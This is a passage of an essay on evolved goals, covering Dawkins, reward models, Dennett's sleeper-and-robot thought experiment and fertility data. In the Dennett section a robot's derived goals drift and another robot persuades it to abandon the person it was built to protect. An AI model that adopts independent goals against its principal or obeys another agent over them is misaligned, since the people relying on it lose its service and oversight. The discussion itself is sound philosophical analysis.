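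The surgeon in training who takes the pill is not close to that condition. She can plan years ahead, but her plans serve ambition, pleasure, friendship and other things she cares about for their own sake. She has this kind of freedom because the trend stopped short of its conclusion. Dawkins also left out what would make a brain follow the single instruction. The animal would have to *want* its genes to survive as strongly as a hungry animal wants food.

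### Why the list of rewards has not disappeared

Whether selection would ever favour the single instruction is a question that economists have tried to answer. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, imagined an individual who can accept or refuse an option, such as eating a meal that is risky to obtain. Either choice gives some chance of surviving to reproduce, and the individual has only imperfect evidence about both chances. Succeeding is worth 1 to the individual. Selection can also attach a pleasure, *y*, to the act of eating itself. The individual then eats if

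*y* + *d* > 0

where *d* is how much the individual thinks eating would raise the chance of success. With *y* = 0 the individual eats only when that seems likely to help, which is very close to Dawkins's single instruction. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that *y* = 0 is best if the individual interprets the evidence flawlessly. If not, some other value of *y* is nearly always better.

Suppose that eating would raise a woman's chance of success by 0.1 because a famine is coming. After years of good harvests she underrates that danger, and because getting the food is risky, she estimates *d* = −0.05. If *y* = 0, she refuses the food and loses the 0.1. If the pleasure of eating adds *y* = 0.08, then *d* + *y* = 0.03 and she eats. But the pleasure is just as strong on a day when eating really would lower her chance by 0.05. Even if she judges this correctly, the pleasure makes her eat when she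 shouldn't. Selection favours the pleasure if it prevents more harm than it causes.

Samuelson and Swinkels argued that selection can adjust a person's tastes much more easily than it can improve her judgement by building in knowledge. If people vary in how much they like carrots, those with the most useful degree of liking will tend to leave more descendants, however complicated the chemistry is. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take far more trial and error. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and Samuelson and Swinkels thought it would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do. People can't learn these things from experience in time either, because nobody has enough babies to discover which nutrients make them healthy.

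In this model, a reward only has to make up for what the individual doesn't understand. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. The list of built-in rewards could therefore shrink as understanding grew, which is roughly the trend Dawkins described. That people still have so many of these tastes suggests that our ancestors' understanding remained far from complete.

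The same reasoning applies to temptation. Cashews are harder to resist in a bowl on the table than in the pantry, and Samuelson and Swinkels argued that selection could favour this difference. A hunter can learn a good deal about whether a particular trip is worthwhile, but famines are too rare for him to learn when he can safely skip a meal. His judgement therefore deserves more trust about the trip than about the meal, so food within reach should tempt him more than food he would have to go and get. If so, a man who struggles to resist a bowl of nuts may feel divided because of a mechanism that served his ancestors' genes well, and his inner conflict is no evidence that he is rebelling against his own.

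Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Evolutionary history reflects the fact that food has reliably helped survival, while only the individual can know where food is today. They proved that, under certain assumptions, someone with a built-in regard for offspring and an additional liking for things such as food can make the best choice in light of both kinds of knowledge. Such a person would accept fewer expected children in exchange for more food. Although the liking looks like an independent goal at odds with the genes, in the model it corrects the person's own estimate of the children to be gained or lost, which leaves out part of the value of food. A real conflict appears only when circumstances change and the liking no longer corrects the estimate.

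These proofs are about simplified creatures and do not measure how any real animal values its food. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objected that Robson's earlier accounts ignored other ideas in evolutionary theory, and pointed to specialised mental mechanisms and quick rules of thumb. If people work that way, they may have no single scale for weighing food against children. The models still give good reason to doubt that selection would move steadily towards Dawkins's single instruction.

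### A programmer without foresight

A chess programmer knows what winning is, wants the program to win, and can think about positions that have never occurred. Genes do none of this, but much of Dawkins's argument holds despite the difference. The time lag depends on relative speeds and would be the same whether or not anyone had planned the animal. White fur and a liking for sweetness need only variation, inheritance and a difference in the number of surviving young to evolve. Learning and simulation could have evolved in the same way, provided that each small improvement was useful when it appeared. Rayo and Robson write of Nature choosing a person's tastes, but they explain that this is a metaphor for trial and error over generations.

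After the computer analogies, Dawkins reminded readers that evolution happens step by step, as genes outdo their rivals. His example was how honey bees respond to foul brood, a disease that attacks the grubs in their wax cells. Workers of some strains uncap the infected cells and throw the grubs out of the hive. Other strains don't, and suffer more from the disease. W. C. Rothenbuhler crossed a strain that cleaned with one that did not, and none of the hybrid hives cleaned. When he crossed the hybrids back to the cleaning strain, some of the new hives did the whole job, some did nothing, and some uncapped the cells but left the grubs inside.

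Rothenbuhler guessed that there were two genes, one for uncapping cells and one for throwing out grubs. If so, some of the idle hives should have the throwing-out gene but never use it, because their workers did not open the cells. When he removed the caps himself, half of the idle bees began throwing out grubs, the proportion expected if bees inherit the two genes independently. Dawkins added that the uncapping gene might work by giving bees a taste for infected wax. That would amount to a reward list with one item, and the gene could spread without anyone foreseeing the disease, because hives with both genes lost fewer young.

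Instructions need a planner if they have to suit conditions that have never arisen. The Andromedans wrote a program for worlds they knew nothing about, but genes are shaped by past conditions, so the story is a bad guide to them here. An animal has a white coat because its ancestors lived in snow. Genes that help animals to learn spread because learning was useful in the varied conditions their ancestors met, and its usefulness in a supermarket is a by-product. Calling saccharine an oversight is misleading, because genes can't think and so can't overlook anything.

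The single instruction is also far easier for a planner to provide, because a programmer who has the idea of gene survival can write it in a line. Selection could reach the same result only through brains that already had some idea of descendants or relatives, and only if wanting more of them worked better at every stage than liking food and sex. A programmer whose chess program loses to a trick can also find and correct the fault before the next game, but when a taste begins to do harm, selection can only change the proportions of variants already in the population, which takes generations.

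### Archi-purpose and neo-purpose

The last of Dawkins's Royal Institution lectures, *Growing up in the universe* (1991), treated purpose as something that evolved brains create. *The Evolution of Human Purpose* (1992) contrasted a bird's tail, which natural selection shaped, with an aeroplane's tail, which somebody designed. Dawkins named the two kinds of purpose in a 2009 lecture, "The Purpose of Purpose". The blog Sandwalk (2009) reproduced part of the abstract. *Archi-purpose* is the appearance of purpose that natural selection produces, and *neo-purpose* is true, deliberate purpose, which comes from brains. He argued that the capacity for neo-purpose is itself an adaptation and so has an archi-purpose, but that in humans the archi-purpose can be "eclipsed and even reversed".

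The fullest account of the talk is Wesley Elsberry's report for The Panda's Thumb, *Richard Dawkins and "The Purpose of Purpose"* (2009), which covers the version Dawkins gave at Michigan State University that March. Dawkins again described the brain as an on-board computer that sets goals and simulates what might happen. He accepted that a guided missile has a neo-purpose because it seeks a target, whereas a cannonball does not. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which describes neo-purpose as deliberate. The governor he discussed in 1976 also had a goal, but nobody would say that it intended to run at a certain speed.

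Dawkins added in the lecture that people are flexible enough to take up a new goal, but may then pursue it with the inflexible drive that evolved for older ones. They can devote a lifetime to a religious, military or political cause, inventing sub-goals along the way. He gave the example of Colonel Nicholson in the film *The Bridge on the River Kwai*, a prisoner of war so determined to prove what his men can build that he forgets he should be hindering the enemy. This example illustrates independent goals much better than saccharine does, because such a person finds another way to the same end if a plan fails.

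Dawkins's other examples are more mixed. According to The Panda's Thumb, he spoke of the "subversion" of hunger by rich food, of sex by contraception, and of parental care by the adoption of kittens. He also mentioned sheepdogs, whose herding is an altered form of the way wolves stalk prey. But human breeders altered it by choosing which dogs would have puppies. A collie that herds sheep has not subverted anything, and its herding helps its genes spread when breeders select for it. Overeating doesn't require a new goal either, because an old appetite is enough when food is plentiful.

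A member of the Michigan audience asked whether the ability to set new purposes was adaptive rather than a subversion. Dawkins found the suggestion interesting, and it was close to his own thesis. The blog Chris Townsend Outdoors (2009), whose author also heard him lecture that year, reports Dawkins's closing message as being that neo-purpose is an evolutionary adaptation. Even so, not every purpose a person adopts has to help their genes. The reasoning is the same as for sweetness. If most of the goals people set themselves in the past led to food, safety or allies, the ability to set goals could spread even though some people used it to become hermits.

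## Dennett's thought experiment: a sleeper protected by a robot

The Andromeda story explains why genes must delegate, but the computer in it may be doing just what its makers wanted. Dennett invented a case in which a machine turns against the person it serves. He published it in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and retold it in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He was writing about meaning rather than rebellion, and wanted to know whether a machine's inner states can really be about anything. He took from Dawkins the premise that people are themselves "robot vehicles" for their genes.

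### Designing the robot

Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to lie in a chamber cooled almost to absolute zero until 2401. The chamber will need power and protection for more than four hundred years. Her children and grandchildren will die long before 2401, and it would be rash to rely on later descendants to care about the chamber. She has to build something that can look after it without them.

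Dennett described two strategies. The sleeper can build a fixed installation at a site with plenty of water and sunlight. This is cheaper, but the installation can't move if somebody decides to build a motorway through it. Or she can put the capsule inside a giant robot, which can move away from danger and look for energy and spare parts. Dennett compared the installation to a plant and the robot to an animal, and chose the robot.

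A robot that moves about needs some kind of vision to steer by, and sensors to detect when it is running low on power. Wherever its program can branch, it should tend to take the branch most likely to serve the sleeper. Dennett called these branchings "choices", but said he didn't mean to imply free will or consciousness, since every computer program branches according to some test of its data. He also advised making the robot able to tell things apart only as finely as it will probably need to, because it has a lot to do and must do it fast.

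Dennett imagined that visitors from another galaxy are due in 2401, so many other people have also gone to sleep in robots in order to be there. The sleeper's robot must compete with these robots for energy and safety, so it has to estimate whether an alliance is worth joining and watch for cheap "parasite" robots that prey on expensive ones. It has no foolproof way of telling friends from foes and little time to calculate, so it has to take risks, as a chess player does.

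The sleeper can't help with any of this, because once she is asleep she has even less control over the robot than engineers on Earth have over a spacecraft on Mars. She also can't predict the robot's circumstances in enough detail to build in the best response to each, so the robot must form its own secondary goals, based on its present situation and its ultimate goal of preserving her until 2401.

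### How the robot's goals drift

These secondary goals may lead the robot into projects that last a century, some of them unwise. Dennett added that it may act against the sleeper's purposes and even destroy itself, perhaps because another robot has convinced it "to subordinate its own life mission to some other". All its preferences derive from those she gave it, but acting on them may no longer serve her. The robot is still an artifact that does only what its engineering permits, but the aims it follows are now "partly of its own devising".

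This description covers two kinds of failure. A robot that spends eighty years digging a mine and finds nothing is still trying to protect the sleeper but has chosen the wrong means. A robot that abandons her for another cause has a new, independent goal.

Dennett did not explain how a robot built to put the sleeper first could come to abandon her. A robot that worked out every secondary goal afresh from the ultimate one would drop any project that stopped helping her. His advice about economy suggests one answer. Suppose the robot joins others in guarding a dam that supplies them with electricity. Checking every morning whether this is still best for the sleeper takes time, so the robot stores "guard the dam" as a standing goal. The shortcut works for two centuries. Then the river dries up, and the robot keeps guarding the dam while the sleeper's capsule slowly warms. This is a stand-in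 failure, like eating saccharine. If the robot also invented new ways to defend the useless dam, guarding it would have become an independent goal.

Persuasion by another robot is harder to classify, because that robot has a client too. If a parasitic robot talks the sleeper's robot into handing over its batteries, the sleeper's robot is now serving the parasite's client instead of its own. Similarly, a small bird that feeds a cuckoo chick harms its own genes and helps the cuckoo's. Neither the robot nor the bird has become more independent. Dennett's contrast with plants suggests a better test. He thought we could explain everything a plant does by treating it as a survival machine, but that some of what the robot does would make no sense on that basis. To count as independent, the robot should behave in ways that also make no sense as service to anyone else's client.

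### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the property of being about something. Dennett explained in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that many of them distinguish two types. A thought about Paris seems to be about Paris directly, so it has *original* meaning. A written description of Paris has *derived* meaning, because it is about Paris only if its writer meant it to be. Dennett borrowed an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The sentence "Our mothers bore us" may be a complaint about dull mothers or a remark about birth, and the marks on the page cannot settle which.

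The philosopher John Searle holds that computer programs have only derived meaning, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed about simple artifacts. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, Dennett recalls asking Fodor about a vending machine that accepts a worthless slug as a coin. Fodor instantly called the case irrelevant because such a machine has only derived meaning. Dennett agreed about the vending machine, since whether it has made a mistake depends on what its users want. If they move a machine made for American quarters to Panama to take a local coin that it can't distinguish from a quarter, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake.

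The hibernation case tests whether the same verdict can apply to every artifact. The argument has four steps:

1. Anything built to serve someone has only the meaning it borrows from that person, however complicated it becomes. Dennett called this assumption "client centrism".
2. The sleeper built the robot to serve her, so its goals and perceptions have only borrowed meaning, even while it is working against her.
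3. Natural selection built people as survival machines for their genes.
4. People's thoughts therefore have only borrowed meaning too, and the genes are the lenders. "They are the Unmeant Meaners, not us!"

The conclusion sounds absurd, since genes can't think about Paris. Dennett responds to it differently in his two versions of the thought experiment. In passages from the earlier version, quoted in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006), he accepts the conclusion and says that human meaning is real but derives from natural selection, just as the meaning of robots and maps derives from us. In 1995 he offered this as one of two options and recommended the other, to give up client centrism and accept that the robot's states have real meaning because of how it deals with the world. On this view, genes are the original source of human meaning, but people can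 use experience and culture to build something "almost entirely independent" on top of it.

The second option fits better with the rest of the 1995 book, where Dennett warns against inferring what a thing means or does now from what it meant or did originally. Client centrism seems to involve that mistake about the robot. In both versions, however, a capable enough robot has real meaning if people do.

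John McCarthy (1986), a founder of AI research, wrote to thank Dennett for the chapter and said it had "really fathomed" their difference with Searle. But he thought machines whose behaviour fits two interpretations, as the vending machine's does, were rare and misleading examples. He compared interpreting a machine to solving a coded message, which almost never has two sensible solutions unless it is very short. He wrote that a reasonably elaborate robot would also have only one interpretation. If he was right, an observer who watched the robot for long enough could work out what it was pursuing without asking the sleeper what she had intended. That gives some support to Dennett's later view that the robot's goals are its own.

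### The defenders of original meaning

By Dennett's account, Searle and Fodor denied that the robot's meaning would be real, however well it managed its affairs, though they did not deny that somebody could build it. In *Kinds of Minds* he replied with another robot, which pushes a trolley round a supermarket and consults a note it has written to itself. The note is a reminder to buy a half gallon of milk only if it costs less than two separate quarts, because quarts are easier to carry. The robot's engineers may have installed this rule, or the robot may have learned it from experience and may later drop it. Dennett argued that the more of this work the robot does itself, the stronger its claim to be the author of its own meanings. It can write a useful note without having any original meaning to give the note, and he suggested that the same may be true of people.

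Fred Dretske, a philosopher who had written about how mental states can misrepresent things, proposed as a compromise that an artifact could acquire original meaning but could not have it when it was first made. Dennett compared this to looking for the first member of a species, when species emerge gradually. He also asked why a robot's own experience should count when the history behind its design does not, if both produce the same working parts.

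A defender of original meaning can also accept that evolution built the brain and deny that it lent the brain any meaning. Evolution also built fireflies, but their genes don't glow, so a firefly's light isn't borrowed from them. Searle held that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that running a program is not enough. If so, the sleeper and her robot differ in how they work, and it doesn't matter that both are survival machines. The hibernation case can't refute this, because it doesn't explain how brains produce understanding. It does answer the simpler argument that the robot's meaning must be borrowed *because* somebody built it for a purpose. If natural selection counts as a builder, that argument applies to people as well.

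In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett wrote that he had been dumbfounded that many philosophers were willing to dismiss the idea that people are survival machines as too radical to take seriously. He held that human bodies come from a design process that tracks, "in the first instance", the interests of genes, and that biologists disagreed only about how important this was. He blamed the dismissal on a naive hostility to Darwinism in the humanities, which he thought some popularizers had fed with misinformation, and said he had decided to write *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* to correct it. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects the third step of his argument, but a philosopher can accept everything the postscript says about bodies and still deny that thoughts get their meaning from genes.

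Nanay attacked the third step from within the philosophy of biology. If human meaning derives from natural selection, selection must help explain why people have the minds they have. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that selection can't explain why an individual has a trait, because it only eliminates individuals. Suppose an animal is born with a useful new trait and passes it on to a daughter, while the animal's brother, who lacks the trait, dies young. The daughter has the trait because she inherited her parent's mutation, and she would have it even if her uncle had lived.

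Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain traits when it is cumulative, with each change building on earlier ones. Simple arithmetic supports her side of the debate, though Nanay thought it looked rather shaky. Suppose a trait needs two mutations, and the second occurs once in a million births. If ten animals with the first mutation are born in each generation, the two should occur together about once in 100,000 generations. If selection spreads the first mutation until a million carriers are born in each generation, they should occur together about once a generation. The uncle's death makes no difference to his niece, but many such deaths affect which traits can evolve later. Nanay also conceded that Dennett needs to explain only why meaning is present in the human population, not why any one person has it.

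### What the case can show about rebellion

Dennett called stories of this kind "intuition pumps". He defined them as little stories meant to provoke a "table-thumping intuition" in favour of some thesis, as quoted in Philosophy Now's *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C Dennett*. He admired them, but remarked in *Intuition Pumps* that the great ones in the history of philosophy are "technically full of holes".

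The hibernation story shows that a machine built for one purpose could end up pursuing another without any miracle. One intelligible case is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible. But Dennett wrote only that the robot *may* go astray, and the story gives no basis for estimating how many capsules would be lost if a thousand sleepers built such robots.

A figure for robots would not carry over to animals either. The sleeper builds one robot, which gets one try, whereas genes have been through a vast number of generations, and lineages whose behaviour strayed too far from leaving descendants have died out. We should therefore expect an animal living much as its ancestors did to drift less than the first robot of its kind. In new conditions the robot may drift less, because the sleeper can imagine a motorway that nobody has planned yet and fit the robot with a warning device, while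 selection can work only with what has already happened.

Dennett thought this contrast was easy to exaggerate. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he agreed that natural selection has no foresight and that nothing guarantees the right variation will turn up. But he saw only differences of degree between selection and a human engineer, since some engineers are dull and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. This is reasonable as a point about design, but it doesn't extend to wishes, because even a dull engineer wants something. If the robot abandons the sleeper, she loses the future she hoped to see. A gene has no hopes, so it doesn't lose anything in this sense when it dies out.

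People also differ from Dennett's robot in that they aren't born with the goal of spreading their genes. The robot begins with the ultimate goal of preserving the sleeper and gradually drifts away from it. The surgeon in training who takes the pill never had the goal of spreading her genes, so companions can't have persuaded her to give it up.

Self-destruction also has different consequences for the sleeper and for genes. If the robot destroys itself, the sleeper dies with it, so it has failed her. But by Hamilton's rule, a woman who dies saving three siblings has served her genes well if each sibling has as many children as she would have had.

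## Appetite and family size: do people act against their genes?

Dennett's robot starts with one overriding goal, to protect the sleeper, but people have no such general goal of spreading their genes. In the 1970s and 1980s some biologists and anthropologists nevertheless argued that people behave very much *as if* they had that goal, whatever they think they are doing. If so, rebellion should be rare, and the small families of rich countries must somehow help the parents' genes. Other researchers expected evolved desires to stop helping people spread their genes once circumstances had changed enough. The two groups disagreed about what people in modern cities would do, so family records can help decide between them.

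### Two predictions

The zoologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologists Paul Turke and Laura Betzig, all of the school of Darwinian anthropology, expected people to adjust so flexibly to their circumstances that most of what they did would still promote their inclusive fitness. One way to test this was to find out what people strive for and count the children of those who got it. Turke and Betzig (1985) did this on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll where 446 people lived mainly on taro, breadfruit and fish. The islanders sought wealth and positions of status whenever they could, and those who had them tended to have more children. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that researchers have often found the same link in other small-scale societies, though it is far from universal.

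The anthropologists Donald Symons and John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides thought such counts addressed the wrong question. Symons (1990) wrote in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is to make a claim about the past. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) added in *The Past Explains the Present* that present selection cannot explain how present organisms work. When an animal does behave in a way that helps its genes, it does so because past selection gave it certain mechanisms and its surroundings still resemble those in which the mechanisms evolved.

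Their case against a general drive for fitness has four steps:

1. No animal can perceive fitness. It depends on how many copies of a gene reach later generations compared with its rivals, and by then the animal is dead.
2. No single thing that an animal *can* perceive always goes with fitness. What helps a woman choose a husband won't help her to avoid rotten meat or calm a crying baby, and a second helping that saves a starving man may harm a fat one.
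3. An instruction to do whatever spreads the genes would therefore give a brain nothing to respond to. Selection can only favour brains that respond to detectable things, such as a sweet taste or a bad smell.
4. The result is a large number of specific mechanisms, and no general wish for fitness that could overrule them when they stop working.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, stated the conclusion in words that writers on AI later took up: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" (quoted in LessWrong Wiki, *Adaptation executors*). An adaptation-executer runs the mechanisms it has inherited, whether or not they still benefit its genes.

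People who have eaten too many calories and too few vitamins still like cheeseburgers, much as people like saccharine, which has no calories. If taste adjusted to promote fitness, they would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. This is good evidence that taste doesn't adjust this way, but weaker evidence that overeating does much to hinder the spread of a person's genes. A man who dies of heart disease at 65 has usually had all his children already, and may have helped to raise some grandchildren.

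In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker used the argument to correct a reviewer who had written that birds which mate outside the pair usually aim to make babies, whereas human adulterers try to avoid them. Pinker replied that the birds have no such aim, since they don't know that mating produces chicks. They only want to mate, just as a hungry fox only wants the vole. He thought hardly any people try to spread their genes either, and named as an exception a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen.

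The second and third steps are less secure than the first. A chess program can't tell in the opening that it is winning, but it can still have winning as its goal and learn which positions tend to lead to a win. People can't see gene copies, but they can see and count children. The argument explains why nobody evolved a wish for inclusive fitness, but it doesn't rule out a strong wish for children or grandchildren, which would have worked nearly as well for most of human history.

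The Ifaluk case cannot settle the dispute, because both schools expect an islander to want status and to have more children when he gets it. Their predictions differ for a place where status no longer brings children. There, a fitness-maximiser would lose interest in promotion, or at least use the extra salary to raise a larger family, while an adaptation-executer would still want the promotion.

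### Status without children

In *Social versus reproductive success*, the demographer Daniel Vining (1986) reviewed studies of modern urban societies and concluded that wealthier, more successful and more able people generally had fewer children. He found the opposite only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. He noted that sociobiologists had most often cited this group as evidence that success still leads to more offspring. Vining called the inverse relationship between success and number of children the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

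Later data fit the pattern less well. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* (2016) notes that early findings of a negative link may reflect the types of data and analysis researchers used. Income can also affect men's and women's family size differently. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, used the Swedish army's tests of conscripts and found that men who scored higher had more children. When they compared brothers, men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more. This is the reverse of Vining's pattern, at least for one of his measures of success.

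But the Swedish result doesn't show that people maximise fitness. Suppose surgeons average two children and porters one and a half. The more successful group has more children, but the surgeons could have afforded six each. A fitness-maximiser would have had six unless the larger family would have left fewer descendants in the end. The level of fertility is therefore a harder problem for Darwinian anthropology than its relation to status.

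Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a given year. In a country with low mortality, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population steady without migration. The United Nations Population Division's 2024 estimates put the world rate at about 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. South Korea's statistical office reported a rate of 0.75 for 2024.

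For *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Pérusse asked men in Quebec about their sex lives as well as their children. Status had no clear relation to how many children the men had, but higher-status men would probably have caused more conceptions without contraception. Pérusse estimated this from how often the men had sex and with how many partners. The old link between status and sex seemed to be intact, but sex no longer led to children as it once had. This is the pattern we would expect from stand-in failure, although the estimate depends on what the men told an interviewer.

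### Do small families pay off later?

Parents of small families might still be helping their genes if a few well-provided children leave more grandchildren than many poor ones. Something like this happened among landless families in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed three generations through church registers. They found that each additional birth added less and less to a landless mother's eventual fitness, because fewer of her children survived to have families of their own. Landowning families did not show these diminishing returns.

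The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off in a modern city. They surveyed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993, and published the results in 1995. The number of grandchildren rose almost in a straight line with the number of children. If limiting family size increased a man's number of descendants, men with a moderate number of children would have had the most grandchildren. Children from larger families got less education and earned less, but this did not reduce the number of children they had.

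The Albuquerque data covered only men and few generations, and did not come from a population register. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used better data on 13,672 people born alive at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, excluding the few who couldn't be traced and those who had emigrated for good. Swedish registers let the researchers follow all of these people's registered descendants to the end of 2009.

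People from small families did very well by ordinary standards. Those from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 of a standard deviation higher and incomes 0.21 of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, after adjustment for the parents' social position and other differences. They were also much more likely to go to university. The benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. It faded over the generations, but some of it reached the original parents' great-grandchildren. Family size explained 2 per cent of the variation in education among the children, 1.1 per cent among the grandchildren and 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren.

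None of this produced more descendants. To measure long-term success, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, and multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the person born at Uppsala. Suppose a woman born there in 1920 had one living grandchild likely to have 1.6 more children and one great-grandchild likely to have 1.8. Her score would be

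1.6 × 0.25 + 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.4 + 0.225 = 0.625

These scores rose steadily with the number of children people had, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. People in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants. Those who grew up in the largest families scored slightly higher than those from the smallest, by 0.12 of a standard deviation, although more of them had died young. So parents with many children left more descendants both because they had more children and because each child, on average, left more descendants.

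Counting descendants too early can be misleading. People in well-off families had their first child later (at 27.2, compared with 25.8, in the generation born at Uppsala), so by 2009 these families had fewer great-grandchildren than poorer families with the same number of children. Much of that gap was only a matter of timing. The generation of grandchildren was essentially complete, and its size correlated with the long-term score at 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the number of great-grandchildren.

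Having fewer children could still serve people's genes if it helps their descendants keep high status. The anthropologists James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested in 1999 that high status may improve survival mainly in rare disasters, when the poor die first. Sweden suffered no invasion or great famine between 1915 and 2009, so the Uppsala data could not have detected such a benefit. But disasters would have to be both common and severe to make up for the children that people forgo in every ordinary generation, and there is no evidence that Swedish disasters have been common and severe enough.

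The other reply is that the scores leave out help to relatives. A childless aunt who paid for her nephews' schooling scores zero. But by Hamilton's rule, her help would have to produce two extra nieces or nephews for every child she gave up. Paying for schooling doesn't in itself add any, and when nearly every child survives anyway, an aunt's help can save few lives. She would have to make her brothers and sisters willing to have larger families. Some aunts may do this, but it seems very unlikely to explain a national average of 1.7 children.

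It is fairly clear that people with small families in this Swedish population usually left fewer copies of their genes, and that the advantages they gave their children did not make up the difference. The data can't show how a third child would have changed the outcome for a particular couple, because couples who have three differ from couples who stop at two. Goodman and colleagues also warned that one group of births in one Western country may not represent others. Still, the result agrees with the shorter studies in America and Europe, and it is strong evidence against the view that modern people maximise fitness.

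### Four explanations of a small family

Researchers have explained low fertility in several ways, and these explanations differ in what they imply about rebellion. Low fertility alone therefore doesn't show that Swedes rebelled against their genes in any interesting sense.

On the simplest view, small families are stand-in failure on a very large scale, because desires that once led to children no longer do. People want sex, status and comfort, and can now have all of them without babies. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) lists this explanation as "adaptive lag", with modern contraception as the main change.

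This view fits poorly with when birth rates fell. In most of Europe and North America they began to fall between about 1880 and 1920, and in France nearly a century earlier, long before the pill. Couples then relied largely on withdrawal, abstinence and crude barriers. A man who withdraws every time gives up some pleasure to avoid a child, which a simple desire for sex can't explain. Couples must also have wanted fewer children. Contraception made smaller families easier to achieve, but it doesn't explain why couples wanted them.

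Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, tried to explain the motive. Human foragers need many years to learn to hunt and gather well, so parents evolved to notice how much training would help a child and to invest accordingly. If parents have a fixed amount to spend, then

number of children = total spending ÷ spending per child

Parents with 12 units of resources can raise six children at 2 units each, or two at 6 units each. Among foragers, extra training was worth giving only up to a point. Wealth was mostly food, and a well-fed woman conceived more easily, so families who prospered tended to have more children.

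Both of these conditions have changed. In a modern economy more schooling keeps bringing higher wages, so the amount that seems right to spend on each child keeps rising. Parents can also spend money on houses and holidays, and past a certain point more money does not increase a woman's fertility. Parents respond to the benefits of training much as their ancestors did, but this now leads them to raise two graduates instead of several good hunters. In this theory a child's skill and success are stand-in rewards, which parents pursue beyond the point where doing so helps their genes. The Uppsala results fit this theory well, because small families produced more successful children but fewer descendants.

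Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that many educated people in the United States have fewer children than they want, which birth rates alone don't show. They study, start careers and look for the right partner, and by the time they are ready their fertility has declined. A woman who wanted three children and could only have one has not rebelled against her genes. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that their own analyses were not definitive tests, since they had done some of them before they formed the hypotheses.

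Other researchers emphasise imitation. A couple may have two children because their friends have two, or because television has made a small, comfortable household look normal. In one version of this idea, relatives encourage people to have babies more than colleagues do, and modern people spend more of their time with colleagues. Imitation can be compatible with the other explanations. A habit may begin for one reason and spread for another, which is why Colleran separates the origin of low fertility from its spread and its persistence. A couple who copy their neighbours without thinking show neither independent goals nor reflective override. Their disposition to copy other people presumably evolved because it was usually useful, so this could be another stand-in failure. If they come to care about the new way of life and rearrange their plans to protect it, it has become a goal of their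 own.

Finally, some people decide not to have children. Pinker wrote in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that he was a horrible mistake by Darwinian standards, but was happy to be voluntarily childless. Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes* gives his line as "If my genes don't like it, they can go jump in the lake." Pinker gave a much more modest account in a film whose transcript the publisher Macmillan provides. He said that he and other people without children had not surmounted human nature, since contraception just lets people satisfy some desires without the biological results those desires used to have.

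The modest account describes stand-in failure and is probably right about many people, but it doesn't fully explain Pinker's remark. Someone who knows the evolutionary argument, considers it and says it gives him no reason to have children has made a judgement about his genes' interest. However, unless Pinker once wanted children, he had no desire to override, and he was joking about a conflict he had never felt when he told his genes to jump in the lake.

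A birth rate doesn't show why people had the number of children they did. Suppose four women on a street have one child each. The first never thought about it, and took the pill because everyone she knew did. The second wanted a brother for her son but put all her savings into his school fees. The third tried for six years to have a second baby. The fourth is the surgeon, now qualified, who badly wanted another child and decided on reflection not to have one. All four add the same amount to the national birth rate, but only the surgeon has shown reflective override. The street's birth rate would be the same if all four women had shown it, or if none had.

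Tracking people's wishes over time would give better evidence. If a woman with one child would gladly have a second once childcare became cheap, she was balancing one evolved desire against others. If she still wants a second child but decides against it even then, reflective override becomes much more plausible. Surveys of how many children people want can distinguish some of these cases, but a wish for two children may itself come from imitation.

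### The genes' slow "reply"

Low fertility also changes the population in which it occurs. If some inherited differences make people more inclined to have children, people who have them will leave more descendants, and the inclination will become more common. The "reply" is only a figure of speech for this change in allele frequencies.

Animal breeders have a simple equation for the speed of such a change:

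*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. *S* measures selection. It is the average among parents, counting each parent in proportion to their number of children, minus the average among all adults. *Heritability*, or *h*², is the share of the variation within a population that goes with genetic differences. A heritability of 0.2 for family size means that a fifth of the variation in family size within that population goes with genetic differences, not that genes cause a fifth of anyone's children.

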